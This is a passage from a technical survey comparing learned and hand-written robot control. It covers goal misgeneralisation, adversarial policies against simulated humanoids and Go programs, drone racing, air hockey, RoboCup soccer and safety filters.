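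They attribute this to training never finding the exact best policy. If training stops within a margin ε of the best average reward, and levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one make up at most a share ε of training, the resulting policy can have the wrong goal. They proved only that this can happen.

To prevent goal misgeneralisation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy actually gets. Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. Its regret is 0 when the cheese is there, because it gets the full reward of 1, and 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, because it gets no reward. A program that keeps the levels with the highest regret therefore fills the training with levels that reveal the mistake. The researchers proved that training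 against a perfect selector of this kind rules out goal misgeneralisation, up to a small margin. In the cheese game, all their practical versions worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner.

The method has to encounter or construct such levels, and it needs a correct reward in them. It also needs a value for the highest possible reward. In the game with keys and chests, the program had to estimate this value from past attempts, and its estimates were poor. The most flexible selector then did worse than ordinary training.

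Armstrong and colleagues asked a person to choose between two candidate goals that both fitted the training data. Their proprietary algorithm had produced the goals from unlabelled pictures from 50 new levels. The person chose by comparing two images, and further training towards the chosen goal raised the share of coins collected from 59.1% to 71.7%. A policy that pursued both goals at once, without the person's choice, collected 65.4%.

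Hand-written rules avoid part of this problem because the programmer states the goal. The rule "go to the coin" cannot turn into "go right" unnoticed. But programmers also rely on coincidences. The student's soccer rules, for example, treated any ball that looked large as close. Anyone who reads the rule can see this shortcut, whereas the CoinRun researchers had to build special levels to find the one their agent had learned.

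### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Opponents can adapt to the robot, unlike changed lighting or moved coins. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an opponent trains only to beat one particular policy.

The tests used four simulated games. Another group had already built the games and trained the players. In the penalty shoot-out, one humanoid kicks and another keeps goal. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed near the goal. In the running game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots. The players had learned by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, which should have prepared them for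 unfamiliar moves.

The attack works as follows:

1. Freeze the policy under attack, the victim, so that it no longer learns.
2. Treat the victim as part of the opponent's surroundings, like the floor or the ball. The game for two players becomes an ordinary learning problem for one.
3. Give the opponent a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw, with no helper rewards.
4. Train it with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

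The attacker needs to play against the victim but never needs to look inside its network.

In the running game, the resulting blocker never stood up and lay contorted on the ground. It won 86% of the games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The runner usually fell over without being touched. The goalkeeper in the shoot-out did not stand up either, yet it beat the typical kicker more often than the normal goalkeepers did. The kicker's own mistakes partly explain this, because goalkeepers that moved randomly or not at all won as many as 30% to 50% of shoot-outs.

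Random and motionless blockers won less than 1% of the running games, so an unusual opponent alone was not enough to beat the runner. To find out how the trained blocker won, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing its information about the opponent's position at a typical starting value.

| | Normal blocker wins | Blocker on the ground wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
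| Blinded runner | 78% | About 1% |

The blinded runner won 99% of the games against the blocker on the ground. That blocker had therefore won because the sight of its body led the runner's network to choose bad movements, not because it got in the way. Blindness hurt the runner against a normal opponent, so the information that usually helped it also made it vulnerable. The results also form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a ranking from matches between normal players can be misleading.

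The attack worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls loses at once. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle it. But the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did. The attack did even worse with the four-legged robots. The researchers suspect that an opponent with more joints has more ways to produce confusing observations, but the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall.

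### Retraining against the attacker

Letting the runner practise against the blocker that beat it, as a defence, cut that blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. But a runner that practised only against this blocker lost its skill against a normal one. When it practised against both, the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new blockers won at least as often as the original had. They also lay on the ground, but they now tripped the runner. Retraining helped somewhat, since confusing the runner from a distance no longer worked. But an engineer who tested the retrained runner only against the original blocker would have thought the runner was safe.

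These results limit what self-play can establish. Matches against fixed opponents, like those Haarnoja and colleagues ran for their soccer humanoid, measure average strength, but even many such matches can't show what weaknesses an opponent trained against that humanoid would find. Training such an opponent gives a lower bound on the weakness. If it wins 86% of games, the best possible opponent would win at least that often. Failure to train a winning opponent doesn't rule out a weakness, because a longer or different search might still find one.

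### Go programs with the same weakness

The simulated humanoids were not especially good at their games. The board game Go can test whether much stronger players resist such attacks, because the best Go programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) applies a similar attack to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned mainly by playing against itself.

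The first trick that worked was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while it was behind. The researchers could stop this with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own territory. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes this patch.

The attacker then learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and to surround that ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. With this cyclic attack, the attacker won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, well above the superhuman level. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

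*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, starting a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the network's structure caused the weakness.

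| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Computing used by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions | Adjusted cyclic attack | 92% | 8% of that used for the defence |
| Practice from cyclic positions | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% of that used for KataGo |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adjusted cyclic attack | 90% | 26% of that used for the defended program |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack developed separately | 81% | Under 5% of that used for the defended program |

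The transformer also lost to cyclic attacks. In a new attack, called the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

The defences did work against the attackers they had trained on. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network with several months of such training beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without looking ahead. Looking further ahead also helps, but a newly adjusted attacker still won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network when the network examined 65,536 positions per move.

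A human player sees at once that these attacks share a pattern, and Tseng and colleagues note that even a novice can quickly learn to defend against them. The networks learned the individual variations but not the pattern they share. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a network that only plays against its equal gains little from exploring positions that both sides misjudge.

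### Attacks on hand-written rules

Go provides some evidence on whether rules do better. A single rule immediately stopped the passing trick for every attacker that relied on it. But the researchers found no similar rule for the cyclic attack, although people can explain the danger to each other in words. A program would have to recognise a threatened ring in all its shapes, which is much harder to specify than a ban on passing. The passing rule also introduced a new weakness, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* documents in an appendix.

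Written rules can be attacked in much the same way as learned policies. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents write programs that attack a simulated humanoid by falsifying its sensor readings and commands, while other agents write checks to protect it. The humanoid always reached its goal when it was not attacked, but did so in 25 of 120 episodes with both attacks and checks in place. One check rejected any reported tilt above 0.35 radians (20 degrees), so the attacking program raised the false tilt gradually and made the robot fall before the check took effect. Lowering the limit to 0.22 radians helped, but the attackers then targeted other sensors. These attackers could change the robot's data directly, which an opponent on a soccer pitch cannot do. The researchers did not test a learned defence alongside the written checks.

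An opponent could also exploit the small striker behaviour tree by keeping a robot still between the ball and the goal. This would work every time, because the tree always responds in the same way. Adding one branch to the tree would handle every such position, whereas retraining the runner removed one way of beating it and left others that nobody could list.

For a few properties, a proof can replace the search for attackers. For example, Mitsch and colleagues proved a guarantee for their braking rule that holds even when an obstacle deliberately steers at the robot, provided the obstacle stays within the assumed top speed.

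## Choosing and combining rules and learning

Few researchers have tested learned and hand-written control on the same task since Asada and colleagues compared the two for shooting in 1996, and the contests that exist have had mixed results. In a 2026 simulated soccer contest where coding agents had to make humanoids walk, only learned policies won a match. A controller built mostly on model-predictive control and a state machine won an air hockey tournament. The teams that win real soccer matches use both learning and hand-written rules.

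### A soccer match for coding agents

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight coding agents on simulated robot tasks. The agents could control the robot by sending it one short series of commands at a time, writing a program, or training a policy.

One task is a two-on-two soccer match between humanoid robots, in which the opponents use a learned policy. The agent has four hours and must command every joint, so it needs a way to make its robots walk before tactics matter. One version of the task provides a graphics processor (GPU), a reinforcement learning library and copies of the match to practise in. The other provides only ordinary processors and no machine-learning software.

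| Does the match wait while the agent thinks? | Equipment | Attempts | Trained a policy | Scored | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | GPU and training library | 12 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Yes | Ordinary processors | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No | GPU and training library | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| No | Ordinary processors | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four winners played using policies they had trained. Without a GPU, agents wrote walking gaits by hand, and many then ran an automatic search for better settings.

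OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played both versions. With the GPU, it trained policies for walking and ball control, added hand-written tactics and won 10–8. Without the GPU, it wrote and tuned a gait and lost 3–13. In that loss, its robots fell 59 times, walked less than half as far as their opponents and touched the ball 54 times, compared with 150 in its win.

The two versions differ in more than computing power. The instructions for the GPU version include an example of how to train a walking policy, which may have prompted agents to train one. There were also so few attempts that, if the equipment made no difference, all four wins would still fall on the GPU side about 5% of the time. That figure assumes the attempts were independent, but some models played several times. Four hours is also very little time to write a gait by hand, since B-Human took years to do it.

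Further matches suggest that walking was the main obstacle. Agents in these matches could read the simulator's full state and rehearse without limit, and they won 5 of 16 attempts, three of them without a GPU. All five winners reused the opponents' learned walking network, which came with the simulator, and none used a policy it had trained itself.

Agents rarely trained policies for other tasks, partly because few tasks supplied the tools. They did so in six of 1,489 sampled attempts across the exam. Agents steered the robot directly in 61% of attempts when the simulation waited for them, but wrote programs in 97% of attempts when it did not. GPT-6 Astra won a badminton match 11–4 by writing a program that tracked the shuttlecock and swung the racket, and revising the program during pauses in play.

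### Air hockey

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition between simulated industrial arms with seven joints. According to *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), every team had to use learning for at least one component, so no entry was purely hand-written. The table shows the top three teams. The qualifying score, out of 100, combines success rates at shooting, defending and moving the puck into position.

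| Team | How it controlled the arm | Qualifying score | Points in round 1 | Points in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | A state machine chose the behaviour and model-predictive control produced the shots. Learning helped to predict the puck's motion and plan contact with it | 73.8 | 15 | 18 |
| SpaceR | One learned policy for the whole game, trained by self-play with sparse rewards and no helper rewards | 34.4 | 9 | 12 |
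| Air-HocKIT | A state machine chose among skills learned with detailed rewards | 66.2 | 5 | 15 |

The winning team reports in *AiRLIHockey* (2024) that it won every match. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the team's faster and more accurate shots.

SpaceR finished one point ahead of Air-HocKIT overall, but a programming fault had cost Air-HocKIT many games in the first round. With the fault repaired, Air-HocKIT lost only to the winner. Liu and colleagues conclude that a hand-written state machine on top works better than a single policy for the whole game, but they note that one faulty part can make a system built from parts fail completely. Seven teams are too few to separate the effect of the method from the teams' skill, and the leading teams had more experience with robots.

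### Drone racing

An older comparison gave the opposite result. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two kinds of model-predictive control at flying a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. The first kind, trajectory tracking, follows a precomputed plan that fixes where the drone should be at every moment. The second, contouring control, follows a path but sets its own timing. All three methods started from the same simple model of the drone. The table shows success rates and average lap times.

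| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, with some properties varied | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when it worked. But the fastest possible plan uses the motors' full power, which leaves little to correct an error, so a small deviation can cause a crash.

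Song and colleagues tested two explanations for the success of the learned policy. Reinforcement learning might simply be better at optimising, so they trained a policy on the tracking controller's own objective. It followed the plan less closely than model-predictive control did, which counts against this explanation. They then trained another policy with the same algorithm but rewarded progress towards the next gate:

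reward = (previous distance to the gate) − (new distance) − 0.01 × (speed of rotation)

Finishing the race added 10 points to the reward, and a collision subtracted 10. The policy trained on this reward passed every gate in the realistic simulator, while the one trained to follow the plan failed. Neither had been trained with varied physics. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it optimized a better objective. A drone that falls behind a fixed plan may cut a corner to catch up and hit a gate. The progress reward doesn't prescribe a route, so the drone can adapt its path. Progress is a helper reward, and a drone rewarded only for finishing would find it much harder to start learning.

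If the objective is what matters, a controller that does not learn should benefit from it too. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*. The progress objective jumps when the target switches to the next gate, which ordinary solvers for model-predictive control cannot handle, so they used a method that simulates many random variations of the current plan and takes a weighted average of them. A variation with cost J gets a weight proportional to e^(−J/λ), where λ is a setting. With λ = 1, a plan with cost 1 gets 7.4 times the weight of a plan with cost 3.

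This controller needed no training and matched or beat controllers that follow a planned path. It still needed hand-written additions, including a rule for when to switch gates and a penalty that keeps the drone close to a gate as it passes through. Zhao and colleagues also argue that learned racing policies fit one track too closely, whereas a controller that plans as it flies adapts more easily to new gates.

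Later assessments of the two approaches differ. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) credits model-based controllers with more consistent results over repeated real flights, at comparable lap times. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of their handling. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) attributes model-predictive control's difficulties there to aerodynamic effects, which make an accurate model hard to obtain, and to the need to compute in flight, which limits how far ahead the controller can plan.

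The air hockey and drone results may differ because the arm could correct its errors, while the drone often could not because it has no thrust to spare when flying at full thrust. When Liu and colleagues added errors to the simulated arm's physics, performance hardly changed, because the arm's low-level controller corrected them. Performance fell much more when tracking of the puck failed or its motion was disturbed.

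### A learned kick inside a behaviour tree

A team from Tsinghua University won two humanoid soccer championships in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. It used the learned kicking policy described in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, but that policy controlled a robot for only part of the match. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, a hand-written behaviour tree made the other decisions:

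1. The tree follows the state of the game, applies the laws at kick-offs, free kicks and pauses, and assigns roles to the robots.
2. The robot best placed to reach the ball becomes the attacker. The others take up positions, block or pass, using an ordinary walking controller that follows speed commands.
3. When the ball is within a set distance of the attacker and the space in front is clear enough to avoid an illegal collision, the learned policy takes over the attacker's joints.
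4. The tree switches back to the walking controller when the ball leaves a set range or a time limit runs out.

The policy needs this supervision because its inputs describe the ball and the goal but no other robots, so it would try to shoot even with an opponent directly in front of it. It also never learned to pass or dribble, which the researchers attribute to rewards that emphasise scoring.

The policy chooses joint positions 50 times a second, using the last second of observations. In training, it received a reward for each goal and potential-based helper rewards for approaching the ball and moving the ball towards the goal. It also received a reward for moving like the people in 106 seconds of recorded walking and kicking. The researchers gave the simulated camera realistic faults, such as a typical error of about half a metre in the ball's estimated position at a distance of 3 m. By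 training with these faults, the policy learned to estimate the ball's position from noisy observations. In the last second before a kick, its error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.34 m for the raw detections.

The researchers compared the learned policy with the hand-written strategy of a runner-up in RoboCup's Humanoid League, placing the ball 1.5 m from the robot. The learned policy kicked as part of its last step and needed about 1.5 seconds to reach and kick the ball, whatever the direction of the goal. The hand-written strategy needed about 2 seconds when the robot faced the goal and about 5 seconds when the goal was behind it, because the robot first walked around the ball to line up.

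These times come from five tests per direction. The comparison also changed the walk as well as the strategy, because the hand-written strategy used the robot's built-in walk. Part of the gain may come from better walking, and a programmer could have combined the old strategy with a faster walk.

In separate tests without opponents, the real robot scored in 80–90% of attempts from positions near the goal and 60–70% from farther back, and it never fell. Each position had ten attempts, so even a position with nine goals could have a true failure rate of almost 40%. In simulation, the success rate gradually declined as the ball's speed rose above 0.5 m/s.

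### Learned decisions on top of scripted movements

Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, divided the work almost the other way round. They kept the vision, walking and kicking code that B-Human had refined for the NAO, and used reinforcement learning to decide where to walk and kick. They trained four policies and wrote a rule by hand to choose between them. They tested the policies by removing one at a time and having a real robot attack a defender and a goalkeeper that could not kick. With all four policies, the robot scored in 6 of 10 attempts.

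| Learned policy | When the rule selects it | What it controls | Goals in 10 attempts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning | A teammate is upright and closer to the ball | Walking and turning speed, or standing still | Not tested |
| Near goal | The robot is near the ball in the opponents' goal box | Walking and turning speed | 4 |
| Ball duel | An opponent is within half a metre of the ball | Walking and turning speed | 3 |
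| Midfield | In all other situations | The angle of the kick | 0 |

With ten attempts each, only the drop to zero is clearly more than chance. No test involved replacing a learned policy with B-Human's hand-written behaviour, so the results show that the policies complement each other but not that they are better than rules. The goalkeeper remained hand-written because its job was simple enough to program.

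The choice of simulator also mattered. The researchers did most of the training in a fast simulator that represents robots as moving rectangles, but they trained the near-goal policy in a much slower one that models the robot's body. On the real pitch, this policy beat a goalkeeper and a defender in 9 of 10 attempts. A version trained in the fast simulator did so in 4 of 10, although the two policies performed about equally well in the detailed simulator.

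The team won seven of its eight matches in the lower division of its league at RoboCup 2024. Because a rule selected the policies, the team could change its style of play between matches without new training. For example, after seeing how well the near-goal policy worked, it enlarged the area in which that policy took over. It beat the same opponent 2–1 in its first match and 8–0 in its last, though other changes may have contributed. A remaining weakness is that each robot works out its own role, so roles can switch rapidly.

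The two teams chose differently because Labiosa and colleagues had well-tuned movements and too little computing power to learn everything, while the Tsinghua researchers wanted the robot to react faster than separate walking and kicking routines allowed. Both systems fit a pattern that Haarnoja and colleagues describe, in which most successful reinforcement learning at RoboCup is used for single components alongside hand-designed parts or strategy.

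### RoboCup 2026

RoboCup merged its two leagues for real humanoids in 2026, and many teams now buy the same robot, the Booster T1. Irving (2026) reports in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* that the number of teams in the competition rose from 4 to 22 in a year. Tsinghua's team kept its title (Global Times, 2026). Smith writes that HTWK Robots from Leipzig, B-Human's opponent in the eleven-a-side match, also used Booster's robots.

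The manufacturer, Booster Robotics, told Global Times that teams no longer need to spend effort on hardware and basic movement, and that developers can move programs from simulation to real robots seamlessly. The company has an interest in saying this. The University of Texas team, however, spent much of the first two days adapting its software to the larger field and to a borrowed robot, whose cameras and firmware differed from those of its own two robots.

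That team finished fourth, and its faults show problems with both kinds of design. Its free-kick code kept trying to pass to a teammate when there was none on the field, which a programmer can fix with one condition. Its striker also took so long to line up with the goal that defenders had time to block the shot. Tsinghua's learned kick had reduced this delay in tests. Still, a championship depends on the whole team's hardware, vision and tactics, so the title is only weak evidence for the learned kick.

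### Hand-written limits around a learned policy

In both soccer systems, rules determine when a learned policy acts. Engineers can also put rules between the policy and the motors to restrict what the policy can do.

The simplest such rule is an action bound, a fixed limit on each command. Labiosa and colleagues, for example, limited the kick angle of their midfield policy to keep it stable. A safety filter takes the situation into account, using a model of the robot to check each command and replace an unsafe one with a similar safe one. A shield also blocks and replaces unsafe actions, and engineers usually derive it from a formal statement of what must never happen.

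Suppose a learned striker runs at 1.5 m/s, makes ten decisions a second and can brake at 2 m/s². A filter allows a speed v only if the robot could keep that speed until its next decision and still stop before the nearest motionless obstacle, at distance d:

0.1v + v²/4 ≤ d

This is a simplified form of the braking rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved safe, and it ignores any acceleration between decisions. At 1.5 m/s the left-hand side is 0.71 m, so the filter does nothing while the nearest opponent is farther away than that. When the opponent is 0.5 m away, the filter limits the striker to 1.23 m/s, and at 0.1 m it limits the striker to 0.46 m/s.

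If the striker has to come within 10 cm of a defender to reach the ball, it arrives at less than a third of its normal speed, so a run-up adds little to its kick. An opponent could exploit the rule by standing close to the ball. The policy may also play worse at these lower speeds if it never practised at them, which is a reason to switch the filter on during training.

Drone racing gives a measured example of how a limit can reduce speed, although here the limit applied to a hand-written controller. With full thrust available, the trajectory-tracking controller crashed the real drone immediately after launch. An earlier version with a lower thrust limit had completed every flight but took 6.12 seconds per lap. The learned policy had no such limit and took 5.35 seconds, with a success rate of 85%. The limited controller was 14% slower but more reliable, which is preferable if a crash would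 destroy the drone.

Adding a penalty to the reward is easier than building a filter, but the penalty influences the policy only during training. In the air hockey competition, teams lost points when the arm moved too fast or left the table area. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with such penalties could stay within the limits in familiar situations and fail badly in others. On the real arms, delays of about 40 milliseconds could make movements that had been reasonable in simulation unsafe, so the organisers added their own safety layer.

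A robot that achieves little can also obey limits easily. One air hockey team had no violations and a qualifying score of 9.5. A baseline that combined learning with built-in constraints had about a tenth of the winner's penalty points, but scored 27.8 to the winner's 73.8. These systems differ in many other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the constraints lowered the score.

### Which method for which part

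Working systems mix the two approaches, so a designer can choose between them for each part of a task. Most of the recommendations below are based on only one or two systems. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed only one thing, as Song and colleagues did with the drone's objective. The row on fast movement also draws on *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026), which reports that policies trained in simulation beat professional players.

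| Part of the task | Features that matter | What they favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the laws of the game and assigning roles | People can state the conditions exactly, and the conditions may change at short notice | Rules | Tsinghua's behaviour tree did this in two championships. The Texas team's free-kick fault is a reminder that rules need testing |
| Choosing between skills | There are few skills, and it is clear when each applies | Rules | Labiosa and colleagues adjusted theirs between matches, and two of the top three air hockey teams used state machines. SpaceR still came second with a single policy |
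| Fast movement with changing contact | Scripts are slow or clumsy, and a simulator is available | Learning with helper rewards, often with human movements as a guide | The learned kick took 1.5 seconds instead of 2 to 5. Trained policies won the simulated soccer match and beat table tennis professionals |
| Movement that people can model well | The robot has power to spare for corrections | Model-predictive control, with learning for the parts that are hard to predict | AiRLIHockey won every match, though only in simulation |
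| Movement at the machine's limits | The physics is uncertain and errors are hard to correct | Learning from a reward for progress | On the real drone, the learned policy succeeded in 85% of flights and the better of the two hand-designed controllers in 50%. Zhao and colleagues' controller narrows the case for learning |
| A task that the robot already completes sometimes | A reliable success detector exists, and practice is affordable | A success signal | Amin and colleagues' arm learned to fold T-shirts faster from success labels, without corrections |
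| A task that an untrained robot almost never completes | Random attempts bring no reward | A mixture: demonstrations, easier starting positions or helper rewards, then a success signal | Asada and colleagues' robot learned little in a week from arbitrary starting positions. Li and colleagues' arm never improved without demonstrations |
| A task in which the method matters as well as the result | A careless method can still pass the success test | A mixture: a success signal with penalties or hand-written limits | Li and colleagues' arm pushed a can that people had always lifted |
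| Limits that the robot must never exceed | People can measure the danger and model how the robot stops | A hand-written filter around whatever policy is in use | Mitsch and colleagues proved their braking rule safe under stated assumptions. Training penalties proved brittle in air hockey, and limits cost speed |
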